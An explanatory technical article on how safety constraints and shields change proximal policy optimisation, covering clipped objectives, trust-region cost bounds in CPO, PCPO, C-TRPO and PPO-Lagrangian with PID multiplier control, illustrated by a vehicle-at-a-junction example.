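# Safety constraints and logic shields in proximal policy optimisation: how they change the gradient update and what they guarantee

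## PPO, safety constraints and the kinds of guarantee

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) as a simpler substitute for an earlier method, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). Engineers now use it to train walking robots, game-playing programs and large language models.

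Plain PPO optimises only for reward. A vehicle rewarded for short journeys will learn to take gaps in traffic that a careful driver would leave, unless its designers build a safety requirement into the training. They can cap the expected harm, penalise it, or place a shield between the policy and the environment to block or reweight unsafe actions. Each method changes PPO's update. Researchers call all of the results "safe", but they mean quite different things by the word.

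### States, returns and the policy gradient

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent in state s takes an action a and receives a reward r(s,a), and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. The agent chooses actions using a policy π, usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ, which gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards in one run, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is just below 1. Later rewards therefore count for less; with γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight. Training aims to maximise the expected return, J(π).

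To improve, the agent needs to know which actions to take more often. It uses the advantage A(s,a), which is the expected return after taking action a in state s, minus the expected return from s when the agent samples the action from its policy. Suppose a vehicle at a junction pulls out with probability 0.4, for an expected return of 13, and waits with probability 0.6, for an expected return of 8. The policy's expected return in that state is 10, so pulling out has an advantage of +3 and waiting has an advantage of −2.

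The policy gradient turns advantages into a change of parameters:

g = E[ ∇θ log π(a|s) · A(s,a) ]

The term ∇θ log π(a|s) is the direction in parameter space that makes action a more likely in state s. Multiplying it by the advantage pushes the policy towards actions that did better than average and away from those that did worse. In practice, the algorithm averages over a batch of recorded steps and estimates the advantages using a second network, the critic, which learns the expected return of each state. The formula is correct only for data that the current policy gathered, so the batch is strictly out of date once a training step has changed the policy. Schulman and colleagues found that repeated training steps on the same batch often led to destructively large policy updates.

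### The clipped objective

PPO is a way of getting several steps out of each batch all the same. Write π for the policy that gathered the data, π′ for the policy in training, and ρ = π′(a|s)/π(a|s) for the ratio of the probabilities that they give to a recorded action. The average of ρ·A over the batch is a surrogate objective: it estimates how much better π′ would do, from data that π collected. The estimate is good while the two policies are close. It gets worse as they part, because π′ would visit different states. PPO therefore takes away the reward for moving far:

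L = E[ min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A ) ]

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range 1−ε to 1+ε with the nearer end of that range. A common choice of ε is 0.2.

Suppose training raises the probability of pulling out at the junction from 0.4 to 0.52, a ratio of 1.3. With an advantage of +3, the unclipped term is 1.3 × 3 = 3.9 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 3 = 3.6. The minimum, 3.6, does not depend on θ, so this sample contributes no gradient. With an advantage of −3, the terms are −3.9 and −3.6. The minimum is now the unclipped −3.9, which still has a gradient and pulls the probability back down. Clipping therefore removes a sample's gradient only when a good action has already become more than 20 per cent more likely or a bad one more than 20 per cent less likely. When Wang, He and colleagues (2019) removed the minimum but kept the clip in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*,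 the resulting algorithm failed on all their tasks.

Each iteration runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps, often in several copies of the environment at once, and estimates the advantages. It then updates the policy by making several passes over the batch in small portions, and the next iteration starts with the new policy. Schulman and colleagues tested the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 scored 0.82 on average, compared with −0.39 without any clip or penalty. The best version that instead subtracted a penalty for KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, scored 0.74.

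### Costs and the cost limit

The standard way to add safety is the constrained Markov decision process, a framework that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. Besides the reward, every step now carries a cost c(s,a), for instance 1 for entering an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. The costs of a run add up, with the same discounting, to a cost return, whose expected value is Jc(π). The problem becomes:

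maximise J(π) subject to Jc(π) ≤ d

The number d is the cost limit. A problem may have several costs, each with its own limit. A policy is feasible if it satisfies every constraint. As with rewards, an action's cost advantage is how much more costly it is than the policy's average in that state.

The constraint applies to an average over runs, so it need not rule out a risky action entirely. The best policy may choose at random between a cautious action and a risky one, taking the risky one as often as the limit permits.

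### Several agents

With several learners, the model becomes a Markov game, in which all agents act at once and the next state depends on their combined actions. Each agent i has its own policy πi and may have its own reward, cost and cost limit; in a cooperative game, all agents share one reward. The joint policy consists of all the agents' policies. If the agents choose independently, the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. Each agent's cost return depends on the joint policy, so the same driving policy may be feasible among drivers who brake for the vehicle and infeasible among drivers who do not. Kushwaha and colleagues count this coupling of constraints across agents among the main difficulties of the field, which they describe as young.

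Independent PPO ignores the coupling between agents. Each agent runs the ordinary clipped update with its own critic and treats the others as part of the environment, even though that environment changes whenever the others learn. Multi-agent PPO also keeps a separate policy for each agent, acting on what that agent can observe, but it trains a shared critic on the global state or on all the agents' observations. This critic gives better advantage estimates and is not needed after training, but it does not stop the other agents' policies from changing. Clipping each agent's probability ratio also does not keep the joint ratio within the same limits. If five agents each raise the probability of their recorded action by a factor of 1.2, the joint action becomes about 2.5 times as likely.

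### Four claims that share the word "safe"

Suppose, for example, that a vehicle has to give way at a junction, and that on half of its approaches another car is too close for it to pull out safely. Pulling out on those approaches has a cost of 1, and everything else has a cost of 0. The designers set d at 0.05 per approach.

A common claim is that expected cost is below d once training has converged. Suppose the trained policy, facing a close car, waits with probability 0.92 and pulls out with probability 0.08. Its expected cost is 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04, so the policy is feasible and the claim is true. But the vehicle still pulls out in front of another car once in every 25 approaches on average, and the chance that it does so at least once in a hundred approaches is 98 per cent. This can happen even when training works well. If short gaps save time, the best feasible policy will pull out as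 often as the limit allows, because waiting more often would reduce its reward.

Some methods aim to keep expected cost below d after every update. The vehicle above may have begun by pulling out on 40 per cent of the risky approaches, at an expected cost of 0.20, and come under the limit only after hundreds of updates. Such early violations hardly matter in a simulator, but they matter very much when an agent learns on a real road. Kushwaha and colleagues accordingly define the goal of safe reinforcement learning as meeting the constraints during training as well as deployment. To guarantee this, a method needs a feasible policy to start from and some control over how much a single update can raise the expected cost.

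Other methods guarantee that the shielded policy is more likely to take a safe action at each step than the base policy without its shield. This guarantee does not depend on the cost limit d. A shield that raises the probability of waiting from 0.80 to 0.88 meets the guarantee but leaves an expected cost of 0.06, which is above the limit.

The strictest guarantee is that the agent takes no unsafe action at any step. Kushwaha and colleagues give examples that require it, such as a robot arm whose motors can be ruined by a single excessive torque, or a car that must always keep a minimum distance from others. They add that such requirements are hard to learn and that engineers often enforce them from outside the policy. This is because the usual network for discrete actions gives every action a probability above zero, so it can make pulling out rare but cannot prevent it entirely. The policy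 that waits with probability 0.92 and one that waits with probability 0.9999 both fail to meet this guarantee.

### Why clipping does not bound KL divergence

A promise about every update has to limit what one update can do, and the usual proofs do this through the distance between the old policy and the new. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, set out the inequality behind most of them:

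J(π′) − J(π) ≥ 1/(1−γ) · E[ ρ·A ] − 2ξγ/(1−γ)² · E[ √(½ KL(π‖π′)) ]

The averages are over states and actions from the old policy, and ξ is the new policy's largest absolute expected advantage in any state. The first term is the surrogate objective, and the second is the surrogate's maximum error. With costs in place of rewards and the sign reversed, the same reasoning gives an upper limit on the rise in cost return, and constrained policy optimisation builds on this limit. At γ = 0.99 the factor in front of the divergence is 19,800ξ, so the guarantee is useful only inside a trust region, a set of new policies very close to the old one. TRPO explicitly limits the KL divergence, whereas PPO only clips probability ratios.

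Wang and colleagues proved that clipping does not bound the KL divergence between the old and new policies. For any policy with at least three actions, and for the Gaussian policies common in robotics, the divergence in a state can be infinite while the ratio of the sampled action stays within the clipping range. For example, suppose the vehicle waits with probability 0.5, creeps forward with 0.25 and pulls out with 0.25, and the batch contains one visit to this state, in which it waited. An update then changes the probabilities to 0.55, one in a million, and just under 0.45. The ratio for waiting is 1.1, which is inside the range, but the KL divergence is about 2.9, and it grows without limit as the probability of creeping forward approaches zero. The probability of pulling out has also nearly doubled, but no clipped term includes that action because it was not sampled. *Entropy Ratio Clipping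 as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same problem, in which clipping constrains the sampled actions but lets the probabilities of the others drift.

Xie and colleagues fairly object that the theorem treats an extreme case with a single data point, whereas real batches are large. Total variation distance, another measure of the gap between two distributions, equals half the average of |ρ − 1| over the old policy's actions. It never exceeds 1 and can replace KL divergence in the inequality above. If every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, total variation could not exceed 0.1. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) likewise concludes that bounded ratios enforce a trust region of this sort. Whether PPO enforces one therefore depends largely on whether it keeps its ratios in bounds.

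PPO's clipping usually does not keep every probability ratio within the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Engstrom, Ilyas et al. (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, point out that every ratio equals 1 at the start of an update, so the first step follows the unclipped objective and clipping does not limit its size. After that, a sample whose ratio is outside the range has no gradient of its own to bring it back, while other samples keep changing the shared parameters. Wang et al. checked over a million samples and found that the combined gradient met the condition for pushing an out-of-range ratio further out in 25 to 45 per cent of cases, depending on the task. With ε = 0.2, the largest ratios exceeded 4 on practically every simulated control task tested, and on three of those tasks more than 30 per cent of ratios were outside the range.

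The clip is still useful. When Wang and colleagues widened it to 0.6 or removed it, ratios and divergences grew much larger and learning failed on all tasks. Engstrom and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with well-tuned settings and found that the maximum ratio consistently exceeded its bound, while the mean KL divergence stayed small relative to 0.07, the limit they set for TRPO. They attributed much of this to the optimiser and to details of the code, such as a falling learning rate. Wang and colleagues tracked the largest divergence over sampled states and saw it rise during training. These findings can both be true, because one concerns the mean divergence and the other the maximum. The maximum is more informative for safety, because a mean over thousands of ordinary states can hide a large change in the few where another car is close.

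Good behaviour in a well-tuned setting also transfers poorly to other settings. Xie and colleagues trained PPO on six simulated control tasks with three-layer policy networks, then with seven-layer ones, keeping the other settings the same. They recorded the largest batch average of |ρ − 1| in each run. With three layers, it stayed below 0.25 on four tasks and went above 2,500 on the other two. With seven, it exceeded 100 on all six tasks, and PPO's return fell on every one. Their objective replaces the clip with a quadratic penalty that always pulls ratios back, and it kept the figure below 0.2 in every run. PPO still achieved a higher return on three of the six tasks with the smaller network.

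Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that the clip can allow a large change even in the probability of a sampled action. In the language models they study, an action is the choice of the next word fragment. Raising a rare fragment's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, far outside the permitted range, although hardly any probability has moved. Lowering a dominant fragment's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.808, which is within the range. With the same figures at the junction, a vehicle that waits for a close car with probability 0.99 has an expected cost of 0.005, a tenth of the limit. After an update to 0.80, its expected cost is 0.10, twice the limit, yet the ratio for waiting is still within the range. The KL divergence in that state is about 0.18, compared with the 0.02 or so that Schulman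 and colleagues measured for PPO's first update on a simulated hopping robot. Qi and colleagues replace the ratio test with a direct estimate of the divergence, and report more stable training.

Many implementations now keep the clip and add a check on KL divergence. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) includes such a check in its theory, stopping the passes over a batch when the divergence measured on part of it exceeds a set budget. This brings PPO closer to meeting the assumption that safety proofs need. However, the check measures average divergence and acts only after a step has exceeded the budget, so it is not enough for a proof that requires small divergence in every state.

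## Constraints inside the trust region

In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO), Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) added a cost limit to TRPO and proved a bound on the cost of each new policy. The proof requires a limit only on the mean KL divergence, not on the divergence in every state. The mean is taken over states that the old policy visits, so an algorithm can estimate it from its data. CPO also tests each update before accepting it.

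### Bounding the change in cost

Write V(s) for the expected cost return from state s under the old policy π. The cost advantage Ac(s,a) is then the average of c(s,a) + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the next state. Now take a run of the new policy π′ and add this quantity up over all its steps, with the usual discounting. The γV(s′) of each step cancels the −V(s) of the step after it, so the sum equals the cost return of the run minus V at its starting state. Averaging over runs gives an identity that Achiam and colleagues take from Kakade and Langford's work of 2002:

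Jc(π′) − Jc(π) = 1/(1−γ) · E′[ Ac(s,a) ]

E′ is an average over the states and actions of π′, with less weight on later steps. The factor 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99, converts this per-step average into a total.

The identity is exact, but it requires data from the new policy, which has not yet run. CPO uses states from the old policy and reweights the recorded actions by the ratio ρ to get the cost surrogate E[ρ·Ac]. As with the reward surrogate, the error arises because the new policy visits different states. For example, a vehicle that learns to drive faster may get close to other cars more often than it did in the recorded data.

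To limit the error, Achiam and colleagues first bound how far the visits can shift. The total variation distance (TV) between two policies in a state is also the smallest possible probability that they choose different actions there, if their random draws match as closely as possible. One different action can alter every later step of the run. Accordingly, the visit frequencies change by at most 2γ/(1−γ) times the mean TV, where the change is the sum of the absolute differences over all states. The error also depends on how costly the new policy's actions are in the states that it visits more often. With ξ now the new policy's largest absolute expected cost advantage in any state, the cost version of the earlier inequality is:

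Jc(π′) − Jc(π) ≤ 1/(1−γ) · E[ ρ·Ac ] + 2ξγ/(1−γ)² · E[ TV ]

The last step is to replace TV with KL divergence, which TRPO already controls. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most √(½ KL), and the mean of square roots is never larger than the square root of the mean, so the average TV is at most √(½ · mean KL). Earlier proofs had used the largest divergence in any state, which no algorithm can measure from samples, so TRPO's use of the mean had been a heuristic. However, ξ still contains a maximum over states. If the new policy would take very high-cost actions in one state that the old policy hardly ever visits, that state alone determines ξ.

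### The CPO update

CPO chooses the new policy by solving this problem:

maximise E[ ρ·A ]
subject to Jc(π) + 1/(1−γ) · E[ ρ·Ac ] ≤ d and mean KL(π′‖π) ≤ δ

The number δ sets the size of the trust region. For a network with thousands of parameters the problem is too expensive to solve directly, so CPO simplifies it around the current parameters. Let x be the change in parameters, g the gradient of the reward surrogate and b the gradient of the cost surrogate. Both surrogates become straight lines. The KL divergence and its slope are zero at x = 0, so its leading term is quadratic, with a matrix of second derivatives H:

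maximise gᵀx
subject to Jc(π) − d + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ · xᵀHx ≤ δ

When the problem has a solution, it is x = (1/η) · H⁻¹(g − λb). Here λ weights cost against reward and η sets the length of the step. CPO recomputes both at every update. If the best reward step already keeps the predicted cost within the limit, λ is zero and CPO takes the ordinary TRPO step. Inverting H would be impractical, so CPO uses the conjugate gradient method, as TRPO does, to approximate H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b.

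Suppose a driving policy has only two parameters. Raising the first makes the vehicle accelerate harder on a clear road, which adds 3 to the return per unit and does not change the expected cost. Raising the second makes it accept shorter gaps, which adds 4 to the return and 1 to the expected cost per unit. The trust region is a circle of radius 0.2 (H is the identity matrix and δ is 0.02), and the current cost is 0.10 below the limit. TRPO would move by (0.12, 0.16), for a predicted gain of 1.00, and end 0.06 over the limit. CPO would move by (0.173, 0.10), for a predicted gain of 0.92, and end exactly on the limit. The constraint's multiplier λ is about 2.27, which reduces the second parameter's component of the gradient from 4 to 1.73.

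The simplified problem ignores curvature in the surrogates, so its solution can violate the original constraints. CPO therefore runs a backtracking line search. It checks the proposed policy on the recorded batch, using the full surrogate cost and the measured KL divergence, and shortens the step until the policy meets the constraints.

Sometimes no step in the trust region can bring the predicted cost below the limit. In the driving example, one update can lower the cost by at most 0.2, so this happens whenever the current policy is more than 0.2 over. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as the trust region allows:

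x = −√( 2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b) ) · H⁻¹b

If the vehicle's policy is 0.30 over the limit, the recovery step is (0, −0.2). This leaves the policy 0.10 over, close enough for an ordinary CPO update to reach the limit. Before that update, the vehicle has to collect the next batch of data with a policy that still exceeds the limit.

### What the bound permits

Achiam and colleagues' Proposition 2 gives the worst-case cost of a policy that solves the CPO problem. Its surrogate cost is at most d and its mean KL divergence is at most δ, so the bound on the change in cost becomes:

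Jc(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ξ/(1−γ)²

Take δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ξ = 1. Here ξ = 1 means that, in the worst state, the new policy's choice of action adds one unit to the expected cost of the rest of the run, such as one more unsafe event. The square root is 0.141 and 1/(1−γ)² is 10,000, so the bound permits a cost about 1,400 above the limit. But if every step costs between 0 and 1, the discounted cost of a whole run cannot exceed 100, so even a policy that is unsafe at every step satisfies the bound. With Achiam and colleagues' settings, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, the permitted excess at ξ = 1 is about 5,600, whereas the cost limits in their experiments ranged from 0.1 to 10.

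The term ξ is small if the divergence between the old and new policies is small in every state. If that divergence never exceeds 0.01, and no action has a cost advantage above 1 in size, then ξ is at most 0.14. The permitted excess is then still about 198, twice the largest possible cost. CPO limits only the mean divergence, which does not guarantee even this bound, because the policy can change completely in a rare state.

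To reduce the excess to 1 with ξ = 1, δ would have to be about 5×10⁻⁹, roughly two million times smaller than the usual 0.01. If a vehicle pulls out in front of a close car with probability 0.10, a KL divergence of 0.01 lets one update raise that probability to about 0.145, while 5×10⁻⁹ lets it rise only to 0.10003. Achiam and colleagues describe an update that guarantees feasibility by adding the whole error term to the predicted cost before comparing the total with d, but they did not use it because its steps would be too small when γ is close to 1.

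Proposition 2 also assumes exact values for the old policy's cost and advantages and an exact solution to the full problem. If the starting policy is feasible, the first problem has a solution, because leaving the policy unchanged satisfies both constraints. After the first update, the new policy may exceed the limit by the permitted excess, and the next problem may then have no solution. The bound does not cover recovery steps, because they do not meet the surrogate cost limit.

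In practice, the old policy's cost is estimated from a limited number of runs. When Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid, a batch held 50,000 steps in runs of up to 1,000 steps, so it may have contained little more than 50 runs. If the cost of a run had a standard deviation of 10, the average over 50 runs would have a standard error of about 1.4, against a limit of 10. The advantages come from a learned critic and also contain errors. On the more complex robots, one setting of the advantage estimator greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient, and CPO took unsafe steps. The line search cannot detect these errors because it uses the same batch and advantages.

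To allow for this, Achiam and colleagues increased the cost in most of their tasks by adding a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps, so that the algorithm would hold back earlier. This is a sensible engineering margin, but its size depends on how good the learned estimate is and is not derived from Proposition 2.

### Why PPO does not inherit the bound

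Proposition 2 applies to any new policy that keeps the mean KL divergence and the surrogate cost within their limits, however the algorithm found it. PPO ensures neither condition, because its clip does not bound KL divergence and its gradient steps can end at a policy whose surrogate cost is above the limit d.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), a recent PPO-style method, approximates a constrained trust-region update. It clips the cost surrogate as well as the reward surrogate, and stops the passes over a batch when the estimated KL divergence exceeds a threshold. The cost clip is conservative because it takes the larger of the clipped and unclipped terms. But the cost limit enters the loss only through penalties, as in PPO-Lagrangian, so the optimiser can accept a violation in exchange for higher reward. The KL check also comes after the step that crosses the threshold. Accordingly,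 Belouadah and colleagues prove a different result from Achiam and colleagues, namely that a sufficiently small step reduces the violation if it is already large enough.

An implementation could meet both conditions by testing the finished update on the full batch and restoring the old policy if either test fails, which would be a crude form of CPO's line search. Even with perfect estimates, this would guarantee only the bound above, which permits an excess of 1,400.

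### Projecting back onto the limit

Projection-based constrained policy optimisation (PCPO), which Yang and colleagues published in 2020, separates the search for reward from the correction for cost. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, a benchmark of safe learning methods, describe the two stages. PCPO takes a full TRPO step x₁, as if there were no cost limit. If the predicted cost is then too high, it moves to the nearest policy that meets the limit:

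x = x₁ − max( 0, (Jc(π) − d + bᵀx₁)/(bᵀL⁻¹b) ) · L⁻¹b

The matrix L defines the distance measure. Setting L to the identity gives Euclidean distance between parameters, and setting it to H gives approximate KL divergence.

In the driving example, x₁ is (0.12, 0.16), which puts the predicted cost 0.06 over the limit. The projection lowers the second parameter by 0.06, to (0.12, 0.10), for a predicted gain of 0.76. CPO reached the same predicted cost with a gain of 0.92 because it used the rest of its trust region to accelerate harder. An advantage of PCPO is that it needs no separate recovery rule. But if the old policy is 0.30 over the limit, the projection moves it to (0.12, −0.30), a distance of 0.32. This is outside the trust region, which has a radius of 0.2, so the surrogate is less reliable when the violation is large.

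Projection did not make training reliably safer in Zhao and colleagues' tests, which compared CPO with PCPO on navigation tasks with eight hazards and a range of simulated robots. With a drone, PCPO was much safer than CPO but earned somewhat less reward. In many other cases it was slightly less safe, and with a six-jointed arm it earned less reward without being any safer. The cost limit was zero for every method, but neither CPO nor PCPO achieved zero violations. CPO earned close to the same reward as unconstrained TRPO but had trouble learning safe behaviour on the more complex robots.

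### A trust region that bends away from the limit

CPO's cost constraint affects a step only if the step would otherwise cross the limit. The policy can therefore approach the limit in full-sized steps, and a small error in the predicted cost is then enough to take it over. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, attribute CPO's tendency to overshoot and oscillate around the limit to this late intervention and to noisy cost advantages. Their method, constrained trust region policy optimisation (C-TRPO), builds the limit into the measure of distance between policies, so that moving towards the limit uses up more of the trust region than moving alongside it.

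In its idealised form, the distance grows without limit as the new policy's true cost approaches d. Every policy within a finite distance is then feasible, so a feasible start and exact updates would give no violations at all. But the true cost of the new policy is unknown before it runs. The practical algorithm substitutes the predicted change in cost, u. With m = d − Jc(π) for the current margin below the limit, it requires

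mean KL + β · B ≤ δ, where B = u − (m − u) · log( m/(m − u) )

and β sets the strength of the barrier. For small changes B is about u²/(2m), so the same rise in cost uses up more of the trust region when the margin is small. C-TRPO treats B as infinite if the predicted cost is above the limit, and its line search rejects such policies.

The practical barrier is softer than the idealised one because it stays finite at the limit (u = m), where B = m. Once the margin is below δ/β, the trust region can therefore reach the predicted limit, where any underestimate of cost leads to a violation. The steps usually stay further back, because C-TRPO computes them from a quadratic approximation that becomes steeper as the margin shrinks. In the driving example with β = 1, the proposed step is about (0.186, 0.022), with a predicted gain of 0.65. It uses 0.022 of the 0.10 margin, whereas CPO used all of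 it. Later steps would again use roughly a quarter of the remaining margin.

Milosevic and colleagues prove a version of Proposition 2 in which δ − βB replaces δ. This tightens the bound modestly. If the barrier term takes up half of δ, the permitted excess in the earlier example falls from about 1,400 to about 990. They also prove a much stronger theorem for continuous-time training, in which the policy follows the reshaped gradient in infinitely small steps. A policy that starts feasible then stays feasible and converges to the best feasible policy. The theorem assumes exact gradients, finitely many states and actions, and a parametrisation that can represent every policy. Actual training takes finite steps from noisy estimates, so the theorem supports the algorithm's design but does not guarantee that any particular update is safe.

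C-TRPO therefore needs a recovery step. Like CPO, it minimises cost alone when the policy becomes infeasible. It also keeps minimising cost until the cost is well below the limit d (80 per cent of d in the main experiments) before optimising reward again. Without this delay, a policy that started infeasible could get stuck at the limit.

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated control problems. Four tasks reward fast movement but penalise excessive speed, and four reward navigation but penalise entering unsafe areas. They trained each method for 10 million steps with five random seeds per task. They recorded final return, final cost and cost regret, which is the sum of the amounts by which expected cost exceeded the limit throughout training.

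| Task | Return: CPO | Return: C-TRPO | Final cost: CPO | Final cost: C-TRPO | Cost regret: CPO | Cost regret: C-TRPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant velocity | 3,107 | 3,099 | 25.1 | 18.8 | 1,324 | 244 |
| Half-cheetah velocity | 2,824 | 2,834 | 23.1 | 20.0 | 1,142 | 105 |
| Humanoid velocity | 5,570 | 5,513 | 16.2 | 12.2 | 117 | 186 |
| Hopper velocity | 1,696 | 1,669 | 25.7 | 20.4 | 3,568 | 1,056 |
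| Car button | 1.1 | 1.0 | 33.5 | 36.8 | 6,067 | 6,300 |
| Point goal | 20.4 | 20.9 | 28.2 | 29.6 | 2,532 | 2,460 |
| Racecar circle | 29.8 | 30.3 | 23.1 | 21.7 | 2,247 | 1,466 |
| Point push | 0.7 | 0.9 | 28.9 | 27.1 | 2,701 | 2,626 |

C-TRPO had lower cost regret on six of the eight tasks, with almost no loss of return. Regret fell by 70 to 91 per cent on three of the velocity tasks. On the navigation tasks, it fell by about a third on the racecar task and by only 3 per cent on point goal and point push, and it rose slightly on car button. Violations occurred during training on every task.

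On the ant task, PCPO was about as safe during training as C-TRPO, with a cost regret of 251, but its return was only 1,710. C-TRPO, which reshapes the trust region, achieved nearly twice that return.

Milosevic and colleagues ran C-TRPO and CPO with and without the delayed recovery to test whether it explained C-TRPO's advantage. The delay made both methods safer, but C-TRPO without it still had lower cost regret than CPO with it. They also added noise to C-TRPO's estimates of future cost on the ant task, and cost regret rose with the amount of noise. The barrier's accuracy depends on these estimates, which may be why it helped so little on some navigation tasks.

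Belouadah and colleagues later ran C-TRPO on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, again with five seeds, to compare it with their own method. Its final cost was below the limit of 25 on all five velocity tasks and on point goal, but above it on the other three navigation tasks, at 28.3, 28.9 and 34.8. CPO's final cost was slightly lower on those three tasks. CPO also had a higher return than C-TRPO on at least seven of the nine tasks, though some differences were within the margin of error. C-TRPO's ordinary updates allow only policies with a predicted cost within the limit, so the excess costs must come from prediction errors or from recovery steps that had not yet brought the cost down.

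## Pricing cost with a learned multiplier

CPO computes a new λ at every update by solving a small optimisation problem. PPO-Lagrangian carries λ over between updates, raising it when the measured cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. The method needs no second derivatives, conjugate gradients or line search, so an engineer can add it to existing PPO code in a few lines. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe it as perhaps the most commonly used algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning. It lacks CPO's bound on the cost of each new policy.

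### The algorithm

PPO-Lagrangian replaces the constrained problem with a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (Jc(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, so each unit of cost subtracts λ from the reward. Training searches for the policy that maximises L and the λ ≥ 0 that minimises it.

Each iteration begins by running the current policy and averaging the cost of its runs to estimate Jc. The algorithm then adjusts the price, with a step size η:

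λ ← max( 0, λ + η · (Jc − d) )

One critic estimates future reward and another estimates future cost, which gives two advantages for every recorded action, A_r and A_c. PPO's clipped update then uses the combined advantage

A = (A_r − λ·A_c) / (1 + λ)

Some versions, including that of Stooke and colleagues, clip the reward and cost surrogates separately and then combine them. They use two critics because λ may change quickly, and a single critic trained on r − λc would then estimate returns for an outdated λ. Dividing the combined surrogate by 1 + λ keeps the update from growing with λ.

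In the junction example, pulling out has a reward advantage of +3 and waiting has one of −2. Another car is close, so pulling out has a cost of 1 and waiting has a cost of 0. The policy pulls out with probability 0.4, so the cost advantages are +0.6 for pulling out and −0.4 for waiting. At λ = 2, the combined advantage of pulling out is (3 − 1.2)/3 = 0.6, and the update still makes it more likely. At λ = 7, it is (3 − 4.2)/8 = −0.15, and the update makes waiting more likely. The combined advantage is zero at λ = 5, which is the difference between the expected returns of pulling out (13) and waiting (8).

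### Why the multiplier lags behind the cost

The price depends on the sum of past violations, so it takes time to rise and fall. In a simplified example, the vehicle's cost is the number of unsafe events per hundred approaches, with a limit of 5. The price λ starts at 0, η is 1.25, and each policy update changes the cost by 0.8 × (5 − λ), so the cost rises when λ is below 5 and falls when λ is above 5. This example omits the division by 1 + λ.

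| Update | Measured cost | λ after its step | Resulting change in cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | −4 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | −4 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | +4 |

At the third update the cost is back at the limit, but λ is still twice its break-even value, so the policy becomes far more cautious than necessary. By the fifth update λ has fallen to zero and the cost is rising again. At the sixth update the measured cost is 5 and λ stays at zero, so the cost returns to 9 and the cycle repeats.

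Stooke and colleagues explain such cycles with an analysis that Platt and Barr published in 1988. Write x for the policy's parameters, f for −J and g for Jc − d, and treat training as continuous in time. A dot marks a rate of change, and α is the learning rate of the multiplier:

ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g and λ̇ = αg

Differentiating the first equation brings in λ̇, and substituting αg for it gives

ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

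This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The term αg∇g pulls the policy back towards the limit, and the curvature matrix A acts as friction. If A is positive definite, there is friction in every direction and the system settles at a policy that meets the constraint, though it may oscillate first. Without friction, and with a constant cost gradient, the equation reduces to g̈ = −α‖∇g‖²·g, so g oscillates for ever with a period of 2π/(√α·‖∇g‖). In the junction model, α‖∇g‖² corresponds to 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, so the predicted period is about 6.3 updates, close to the 6 in the table.

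A larger learning rate for λ shortens the cycle. Stooke and colleagues varied this rate on a task from Safety Gym, where simulated robots must reach goals while avoiding hazards. Raising it shrank the swings in cost and eventually removed them, but also lowered the return. On a similar task, a λ with a high learning rate jumped between its extremes, so the policy spent many updates learning only about cost.

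### Proportional and derivative control

Engineers know this problem from thermostats and cruise control. A controller that responds only to the accumulated error is an integral controller, and the usual remedy is to add terms for the current error and its rate of change. Stooke and colleagues apply the resulting proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller to the multiplier. With e = Jc − d for the current excess, I for its running sum (never below zero), and Jc,prev for the cost at the previous update, the price becomes

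λ = max( 0, K_P·e + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, Jc − Jc,prev) )

Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives essentially the ordinary multiplier again.

The proportional term makes λ rise as soon as a violation appears and fall as soon as it ends. In the junction model with K_P = K_I = 1.25, the excess at the first update is 4, so λ becomes 5 + 5 = 10. The cost drops to its limit of 5, the proportional part vanishes, and λ falls to its break-even value, which is also 5. The cost then stays at the limit. Real training never goes this smoothly, because these gains exactly suit a simple model without noise.

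In the spring equation, the proportional term adds β∇g∇gᵀ to the friction matrix, where β is the term's strength. This never reduces friction in any direction, and it adds friction in exactly the directions where changing the parameters changes the cost.

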